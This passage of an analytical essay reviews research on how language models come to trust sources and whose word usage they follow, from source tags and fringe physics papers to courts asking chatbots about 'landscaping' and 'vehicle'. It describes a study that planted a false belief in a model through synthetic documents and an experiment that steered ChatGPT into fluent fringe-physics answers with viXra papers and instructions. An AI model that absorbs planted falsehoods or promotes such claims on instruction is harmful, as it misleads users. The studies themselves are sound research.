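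The next experiment applied the method to style. When neutral biographies agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When they agreed with novels nine times as often as with newspapers, the model came to prefer novels. This is good evidence that agreement can create or remove trust during later training, but weaker evidence about where the original preference came from, since nobody repeated the experiment at the scale of pretraining.

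Pretraining rewards a model for keeping track of reliability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a single-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next in a passage. But a model can predict that an unreliable passage will contain more falsehoods without treating the passage's claims as false in other contexts, so this is only part of what trust would require.

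If a model trusts sources according to how often they agree with the majority, experts lose some of that trust when most people are wrong. Suppose that specialists and laypeople write about the same 100 medical claims, and that most people are wrong about five of them. The specialists are always right, so they agree with the majority on 95. A typical lay writer shares the five common errors and also makes ten individual mistakes, and so agrees with the majority on 90. A model that trusts the specialists more because of their higher agreement may also follow them on the five claims that most people get wrong. But if lay writers made only the five shared errors, they would agree with the majority on all 100 claims, and the model would have more reason to trust them than the specialists.

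So experts who correct a common error gain from this kind of trust only if they agree with the majority about most other things, and do so more reliably than laypeople. A medical textbook probably meets that condition, but a website that publishes only corrections of medical myths might not, unless the corrections have become more common than the myths. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that a model might come to trust conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings because so much text seems to support them.

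The argument also assumes that a source's record on one subject affects how a model treats it on another. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, this happened only when the same writers tended to be right about everything. Li and colleagues' made-up newspapers always reported the same five kinds of fact, so their experiment does not test whether a model that learned to trust a source about birthdays would also trust it about diseases.

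### Credible names

The names and institutions attached to a text may matter less to a model than one would expect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained the chatbot Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 model-written documents that all treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Rewritten versions of the documents included one that attributed the claims to real, respected people and institutions, one that attributed them to believable invented ones, and one that removed all names and affiliations. The model came to believe the claim to the same extent with all three.

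Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mainly on a test that used highly technical descriptions. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the wording may not have been the cause. How consistent the documents were with each other and how directly they stated the claim both had much larger effects.

This counts against the idea that a model gives a statement more weight because a professor or a famous hospital made it. The documents in each version all agreed with one another, so the result does not directly contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The false claim conflicted only with what the model had learned in pretraining, and a hospital's name might matter more if another document in the same collection contradicted the claim. As in Li and colleagues' work, wording had some effect of its own.

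### Scattered errors and shared errors

A model could also come to favor experts if wrong statements were harder to learn than right ones, whoever made them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov, examines this with 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

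An obvious way to test the models is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and see which gets the higher probability. But suppose the error can take ten forms, and a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its text. It will give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution will win the comparison although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

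share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ_i *P*(false_i)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 per cent against random errors. This preference is real but modest, and much smaller than in the two-way comparison, where the correct solution won 87 per cent of the time. The three smaller models showed no preference on this text. The correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent against a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to three billion parameters also scored about 50 per cent.

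The deciding factor seems to be whether a model can predict the error. In a further version, one visible digit in each problem determined which of ten wrong amounts to add to the answer. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to about 44 per cent, though the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the text. One consistent rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps right, and the correct solution had the larger share, at 55.6 per cent. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

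Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. When solutions following the false rule made up 60 per cent of the text, the model preferred them in 72 per cent of pairs. When they made up 80 per cent, it preferred them in 90 per cent of pairs. Random errors had much less effect. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solutions still had a share of 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency alone.

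A shared misconception is predictable in the same way as the consistent rule. Everyone who thinks that muscles can have arthritis makes the same mistake, so a model can predict it as easily as it can predict the doctor's usage. Patients' mistaken guesses about the cause of a pain vary more, so the correct explanation might do better against those. Krestnikov's test on ordinary text supports the comparison. It used the same substitutions throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and the models did not prefer the originals.

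In other respects, arithmetic is a poor model of how people use words. A false rule for multiplication conflicts with a method that a model can learn and apply to new problems. No calculation shows that arthritis affects only joints, because that is a convention about the word, and "joints" is no easier to learn than "joints and muscles". However, misconceptions about a disease appear alongside a lot of accurate text about it. A patient who complains of arthritis in the thigh may also mention stiff joints and anti-inflammatory pills, and pages about the disease may include the fact that "arthro-" comes from the Greek for "joint". The false rule that left the other steps of a solution right might therefore be a better comparison, but it would be rash to rely on that result until somebody explains why the rule lost. For now, the arithmetic results are a reason to doubt that pretraining by itself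 removes a shared misconception. They are weak evidence of how strongly a misconception would persist in a large model, and they don't measure trust in sources, because the solutions had no sources.

### Where the rejected fact goes

A model that gives one of two conflicting answers may still hold the other. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for both answers inside four models with one to four billion parameters. They trained each model on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same text without the contradictions.

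A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate what each layer would predict as the next word. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more confident until about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept gaining confidence, while the other became less certain as the second answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

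The researchers could also switch a model's answer to the competing fact by strengthening some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Depending on the model, the best overall method worked in 84 to 99 per cent of cases with the invented people, but in only 48 to 78 per cent with real-world facts paired with conflicting versions. They found no single set of components that handled conflicts in general. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits encode the competing facts, and that the model gives whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was fairly coarse and covered only attention heads, so a common mechanism may still exist.

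The biographies named no sources, so the study does not show how trust in a source would affect the result. But its result is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' finding that a model can compute the true and the false answer at the same time. If the same happens with "arthritis", a model that usually follows doctors will also retain the patients' usage, and may follow it when prompted differently.

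### Sources named in the prompt

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so their prompts often contain several documents labelled with their sources. This makes it easier to test which sources they follow. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one attribute of an invented person, product or organisation, such as a nationality or a headquarters. They measured how much the models' answers changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on any particular newspaper's reputation.

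All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without, and 11 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers. Giving a person an academic title had only a weak effect, even though it was the clearest sign of expertise in the experiment.

Repetition overrode these preferences. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model switched to the social media answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when both tables came from the same user, even though the second copy added no evidence. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government's answer. The models were responding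 to repeated text, not to the number of people who vouched for it. In terms of *w*, a government table was worth between one and two social media tables for most of the models.

Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training helped more. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to respond to repeated tables as it would have responded to single ones. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, this training removed up to 79 per cent of the effect of repetition.

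Models also make poor use of direct information about reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option multiple-choice questions after being given a "predictor's" choice and how often it was right. A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among the wrong options provides no information. If a predictor is never right, the option it picks must be wrong. The models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. They also moved further towards it when the stated reliability was 1 per cent than when it was 5.

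With real sources, a model can use what it has learned about them in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to choose the better of two news stories or research papers that had the same content but different sources. The larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across developers. In a test with real articles about 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

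Khan and colleagues counted how often each news outlet's name appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, and the counts did not match the models' preferences. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN had low counts but ranked high. This rules out only the very simple explanation that models prefer the outlets their training text most often links with good journalism, because an article that accuses an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards adds to its count as much as one that praises it. The counts also don't show how often the collections mention each outlet in other contexts. Post-training has some influence as well, since two models built on the same base model had markedly different preferences.

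The results for research papers come closest to showing deference to expertise. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they selected the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time if the subject was health, but only 19 per cent if it was computer vision. They also preferred a leading computational linguistics conference for papers in that field and a leading computer vision conference for computer vision papers. A source's authority therefore depended on the subject. However, the journal's title contains the word "medicine", so a model could choose it for health papers by matching words. Prestige also played a part. General journals such as *PNAS* ranked high in every field, and a physics and mathematics journal called *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist conference for papers on computational linguistics. The models were also choosing what to recommend, so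 the results don't show which of two conflicting claims they would believe.

### Trust in experts or in respectable writing

People also judge expertise by outward signs. A patient can't check what her doctor knows about joints, so she relies on a certificate or a recommendation, and Cappelen and Deutsch point out that people often choose the wrong authority. So a model that relies on signs may still be deferring to experts. But most of the signs in these experiments apply to a much larger group than experts. Formal prose, correct spelling, a newspaper's name and agreement with other text are as typical of a competent journalist as of a rheumatologist. When the experiments did distinguish experts from journalists, by comparing newspapers with scientific reports or by adding an academic title, the expert gained little or nothing.

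Learned trust could still produce effective deference. If rheumatologists redefined arthritis next year, their record on everything else would stay the same, so a model that trusted them because of that record would give the new definition more weight than their numbers warrant. Nobody has tested this with a group that changes how it uses a word. The experiments with made-up tags and newspapers show that the mechanism can work, at least when the text is designed to make one source clearly more reliable than the other.

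The strength of this trust in real text is much less certain. The preferences for style settled some disagreements between equal numbers of passages, and in a prompt, a second copy of a social media post was enough to overturn the preference for a government source. Neither preference comes close to the *w* of 9 that specialists would need in the invented collection, though a smaller advantage could matter after filtering. This trust would probably help the doctors with "arthritis", because newspapers and encyclopedias mostly use the word as doctors do, but it would work against experts where journalists repeat a popular mistake in good prose.

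## Whether models use words as laypeople or as experts do

A researcher can also put the same questions to laypeople, experts and a finished chatbot, without examining the training text, and see which group's answers the chatbot's resemble. This tests agreement rather than deference, but it can rule out some accounts. For example, if a chatbot had simply absorbed a mixture of lay and expert usage, its answers should fall between those of the two groups.

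### How widely a claim about statins applies

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It leaves open whether everyone benefits or only people like those in the trial. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 conclusions like this from psychology and medical journals. They wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also rated its credibility and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

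The 192 laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, while the 240 experts had graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows by how many scale points each group's ratings of the generics differed from the laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
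|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (may be chance) |
| Other scientists | −0.23 (may be chance) | −0.12 (may be chance) | −0.16 (may be chance) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The chatbots read the claims more broadly than the laypeople, who in turn read them more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues had predicted that the laypeople would read them most broadly. In the first column, any weighted average of the laypeople and biomedical researchers would fall between 0 and −0.48, so it could not produce the chatbots' +0.25 or +0.53. The gap was even wider for past-tense claims, where the psychologists were about 0.8 points below the laypeople and DeepSeek was about 0.8 points above them.

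One possible explanation is that experts write less cautiously than they read. Scientists often publish generics even when their samples are small and unrepresentative, yet the experts in this study gave such claims lower ratings. A model learns from what scientists publish, which leaves out most of the doubts they have while reading each other's abstracts, so the model could pick up their way of writing without their caution. Peters and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers may train models to trust scientific sources. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible. The chatbots also gave higher ratings than laypeople on all three scales, so they may just tend to choose high numbers.

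The ratings don't fully separate meaning from belief. A person might say a claim about statins applies to everyone because that is how she understands the sentence, or because she already believes statins help nearly everyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not ask participants which findings they already knew. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established research, which suggests its ratings partly reflected belief. The credibility ratings are more clearly about belief, and ChatGPT's largest difference from laypeople was on that scale.

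The final question was how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64 per cent preferred "this study suggests" and only 6 per cent preferred the bare generic. Laypeople and experts gave similar answers. ChatGPT chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often because it would be clearer to non-experts, but DeepSeek did so only 4 per cent of the time. Although DeepSeek rated the claims generously, it preferred to word them about as cautiously as people did.

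Katz and Zamir (2026) also compared models with laypeople and professionals, in six experiments on legal decisions. The human participants, who included judges, balanced the law against what seemed just in the particular case. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law. The experiments tested decisions rather than word use, but here too the models resembled neither group.

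### Courts that want lay usage

American judges often interpret a law or contract by its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful method would probably be to ask 100 ordinary speakers what the words mean. A model that always used words as specialists do would be a bad substitute for that poll.

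In two concurring opinions in 2024, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom proposed that courts consult language models about ordinary meaning. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden. A child was hurt on it, and the court had to decide whether the work was "landscaping", which the contractor's insurance covered. In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a person threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained". Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of each expression. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) reports that reactions to the opinions ranged from enthusiasm to scepticism.

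He offered the majority view of training text as a reason to trust the model. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people ordinarily use words because they learn from text ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. In the second opinion, he more cautiously described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Even if the judge is right about the training text, his question may not draw on the parts that show how people ordinarily use the word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting from the bench* that a chatbot asked what a word means probably imitates or summarises what people have written about the word in dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. The answer would then reflect how lexicographers define the word more than how gardeners and their customers use it. That definition may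 still be a good one, because lexicographers study ordinary usage, but the judge could have found it in a dictionary.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, advise judges not to ask chatbots such questions. They call it a myth that training text reflects natural language use, and they show that very small changes to a judge's prompt could reverse a chatbot's answer. They would still let judges use a chatbot as a debating partner, to find arguments about meaning they had overlooked.

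### Is a wheelchair a vehicle?

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In 2020 Kevin Tobia published a survey in which Americans said whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Of the respondents, 97 per cent counted a truck as a vehicle, 67 per cent a bicycle, 51 per cent a wheelchair, 30 per cent a toy car, 19 per cent a drone and 5 per cent crutches.

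Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tried to reproduce these results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose it over the newer GPT-4 because they wanted to see how answers varied and feared that a more accurate model would give the same answer every time, even in close cases. They asked about each object 100 times at a temperature of 1, so that the share of yes answers would reflect the model's probabilities.

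They first asked the model Tobia's question. The model's answer was yes every time for 11 objects, including the bicycle, and no every time for three. It also classed the wheelchair, toy car and drone as vehicles more than 85 per cent of the time. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are spread differently, gave a *p* value of 0.0054, so the difference from Tobia's results was very unlikely to be due to chance.

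Engel and McAdams next asked the model to define "vehicle" before classifying each object. It typically defined the word as a dictionary would, as a machine for transporting people or goods. This made the answers even more one-sided, with 12 objects at 100 per cent (*p* = 0.0018). People evidently don't apply the word by checking a definition, since only half of them counted a wheelchair as a vehicle, even though it fits the model's definition well.

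The third prompt described the survey and asked the model to estimate what percentage of participants had said yes. The average estimates for nearly all the objects were close to the middle of the scale (*p* = 0.0019). The fourth prompt replaced percentages with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", and produced estimates much closer to Tobia's results, though the match was still imperfect.

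The first two prompts asked the model to use the word, and the last two asked what it believed about other people's use. GPT-3.5 was therefore better at describing lay usage than at following it, at least when it could answer in words instead of numbers. A good description might satisfy a judge, but Engel and McAdams knew the fourth prompt was best only because they could compare it with Tobia's results. A judge who asks about "landscaping" usually has no survey to check against, and the prompt that works for "vehicle" may not work for another word.

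### Matching a survey without sharing its usage

Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, matched Tobia's results much more closely by having GPT-4o play 2,835 survey participants with realistic demographic profiles. The same kind of test found no significant difference between GPT-4o's answers and Tobia's results (*p* = 0.915). *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites this as evidence that models can reproduce ordinary judgements quite accurately, and argues that courts can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to distrust it.

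A high *p* value means only that the test found no clear difference, and this test can miss important ones. It compares how the percentages in two lists of 25 are spread and ignores which object each percentage belongs to. A hypothetical model that called crutches a vehicle 97 per cent of the time and a truck one only 5 per cent of the time, but otherwise matched the survey, would get a perfect result. Comparing GPT-4o with the survey object by object would be better evidence than the *p* value.

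The survey is also less exact than it looks. Engel and McAdams give its size as 2,835 people, but every percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of people out of 73, which suggests that only 73 people answered this version of the question. With a sample that small, a true share of 50 per cent could easily come out as 40 or 60. One of the 25 objects was "vehicle", and 7 per cent of participants said that it was not a vehicle. Most of them presumably misread the question or clicked the wrong button. A simulation would have to reproduce these mistakes to match the survey perfectly.

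A model could match the average human judgment for every object and still not use the word as people do. Suppose that half the population calls anything that carries people a vehicle, and the other half requires an engine. The first half counts both bicycles and canoes, and the second counts neither, so a survey finds 50 per cent for each. A model that answers at random also gets 50 per cent for each, but a quarter of its simulated speakers would count a bicycle and not a canoe, and another quarter would do the reverse. No real speaker does either.

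Kruse obtained the match by having GPT-4o answer as 2,835 imaginary Americans. If a model gives different answers when it plays different people, that supports the view that models follow whichever speakers the prompt suggests. But it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o uses "vehicle" when nobody has assigned it a character, as when a user asks whether she may ride her mobility scooter in the park and gets a single answer in the chatbot's ordinary voice.

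Conversely, a model can get the typical answer right but not the variety. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply. The models' typical answers were generally within the range of people's answers, but the models varied less. Their answers differed systematically from people's on 19 of the questions, usually by a moderate amount. The difference was large on a question about detaining immigrants, where a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of pairs. These questions are about judgement rather than the meaning of a word, but a court using a model to find out whether ordinary speakers were divided over a word would face the same problem.

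### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues used the largest set of cases in this debate, 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS system inside a car, and the question is whether the GPS counts as a car "accessory". More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged the claims, about 30 per story. The researchers tested 15 models on the stories, most of them small or medium-sized open models and all now old. Apart from GPT-4, they chose models with little or no post-training, because Newsom's argument rests on what models learn from pretraining.

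The researchers asked about each story in nine ways. Some wordings only reversed "yes or no" or the order of two options, while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the claim was, or was not, covered. Only nine of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a story produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. GPT-4 did so on five of the 138 stories. When the researchers changed "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?", the share of stories in which the post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model favoured coverage shifted by 46 percentage points. Even under the simplest wording, six of the models each gave the same verdict on at least 127 stories, so they can hardly have been responding to the disputed words.

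Some of this inconsistency has little to do with word meaning. "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" confuses people too, and the participants answered only one version of the question, so the study does not show how much the wording would have affected them. But a model that changes its verdict because the question contains a "not" isn't reliably following anybody's usage of "landscaping", lay or expert. Lawyers could also try different prompts until they get the answer they want. Jonathan Choi had another model paraphrase five contract disputes 2,000 times each and also found that the wording had a considerable effect.

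With the best prompt wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation between stories in how many people thought the claim was covered. With the cut-off that best fitted the people's answers, the model predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". For the large Llama model, the share of variation explained under the best wording rose from 25 per cent before post-training to 52 per cent after it. This doesn't fit easily with the argument that developers' choices move a model away from ordinary meaning, though post-training may only have made the model better at following the task.

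In one of GPT-4's worst failures, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, and the tub cracks. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people did. The researchers had asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath inside the house is surely one. People may have rejected the claim because paint isn't water, in which case they and the model could still agree on what "internal source" means. A verdict on a claim depends on the meaning of several words and on reasoning about the case.

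Eric Martínez compared models with judges, lawyers and laypeople on disputes about ordinary meaning from real cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78 per cent of the disputes, and Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as the courts. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no good indication of when. Both points seem right. Judges are experts in law but often poor guides to how other people talk, so a model can do better than them and still make many mistakes.

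Newer models have fixed part of the problem, but they can use words consistently and still not use them as laypeople do. In a follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 gave fairly consistent verdicts across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but those verdicts still did not match people's well.

### Physicists and fringe papers

Physics is one place to test a model's beliefs, because experts largely agree and laypeople rarely have a view. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) five questions about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, and six about gravitational waves. Two physicists scored every answer between 6 and 10 out of 10, and ChatGPT's answers broadly agreed with their own.

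The researchers then built two altered versions without retraining the model. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of papers that mostly reject mainstream physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to cite viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. The altered versions' answers were just as fluent, but the physicists marked them at or near zero. According to one answer, the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres, but the physicists know of no basis for this connection. Collins and colleagues use the term "malignment" for promoting misleading claims with methods meant to correct a model's output.

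The alterations changed the models' beliefs more clearly than their words. Both the ordinary and the altered ChatGPT answered that gravitational waves exist and that detectors have found them, but the altered one denied that they are ripples in spacetime. If externalism about reference applies to models, both were talking about the same waves, and the altered one was wrong about what they are. The style of the answers didn't reveal the error. People who write viXra papers know how to use the standard scientific form, and the non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

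The experiment resembles the test for effective deference in which a researcher changes the text in the prompt and observes the output. It shows that ten papers and a set of instructions can together outweigh what the model learned about a subject in training. But it doesn't show how much influence the papers had without the instructions. The researchers could test this by supplying the same papers and not telling the model whom to believe.

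Collins and colleagues claim that the ordinary model gives good answers because mainstream science dominates technical material on the internet. They say that disreputable views are nearly as common as respectable ones in everyday talk. They did not count any pages to support this. The claim about technical material is plausible for terms like "fine-structure constant", which few people outside physics use, and it fits the earlier calculation for "synovitis". However, filters that favour textbooks, or raters who favour accepted science, would produce the same answers even if fringe papers were common online.

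ChatGPT and other models did worse when the question depended on knowledge that specialists seldom spell out. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. In it, a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun circled a black hole a thousand times as heavy. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. A model's agreement with experts on a subject's standard questions is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on unusual ones.

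### How the same methods could test "arthritis"

None of these experiments used a word like "arthritis", which laypeople often use in a way they will accept is wrong. Using Tobia's method, a researcher could describe 25 complaints to patients, rheumatologists and a chatbot, and ask whether each is arthritis. The list should include a pulled calf muscle, which some patients would wrongly count, and gout, which doctors class as a form of arthritis but some patients would leave out. A model that follows doctors would accept gout and reject the calf muscle. A model that just tends to say yes would accept both, and one that just tends to say no would reject both. The statin study could not separate such tendencies from deference, because its experts gave lower ratings than laypeople on every scale.

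The researcher could then tell everyone the rheumatologists' answers and ask again, this time about a pulled thigh muscle. Patients who share the doctors' meaning should now deny that it is arthritis, as Burge's patient would. If the chatbot also denied it, that would show that it can apply a correction to a new case within one conversation. To learn whose usage it had taken from training, she would have to rely on its answers from before the correction.
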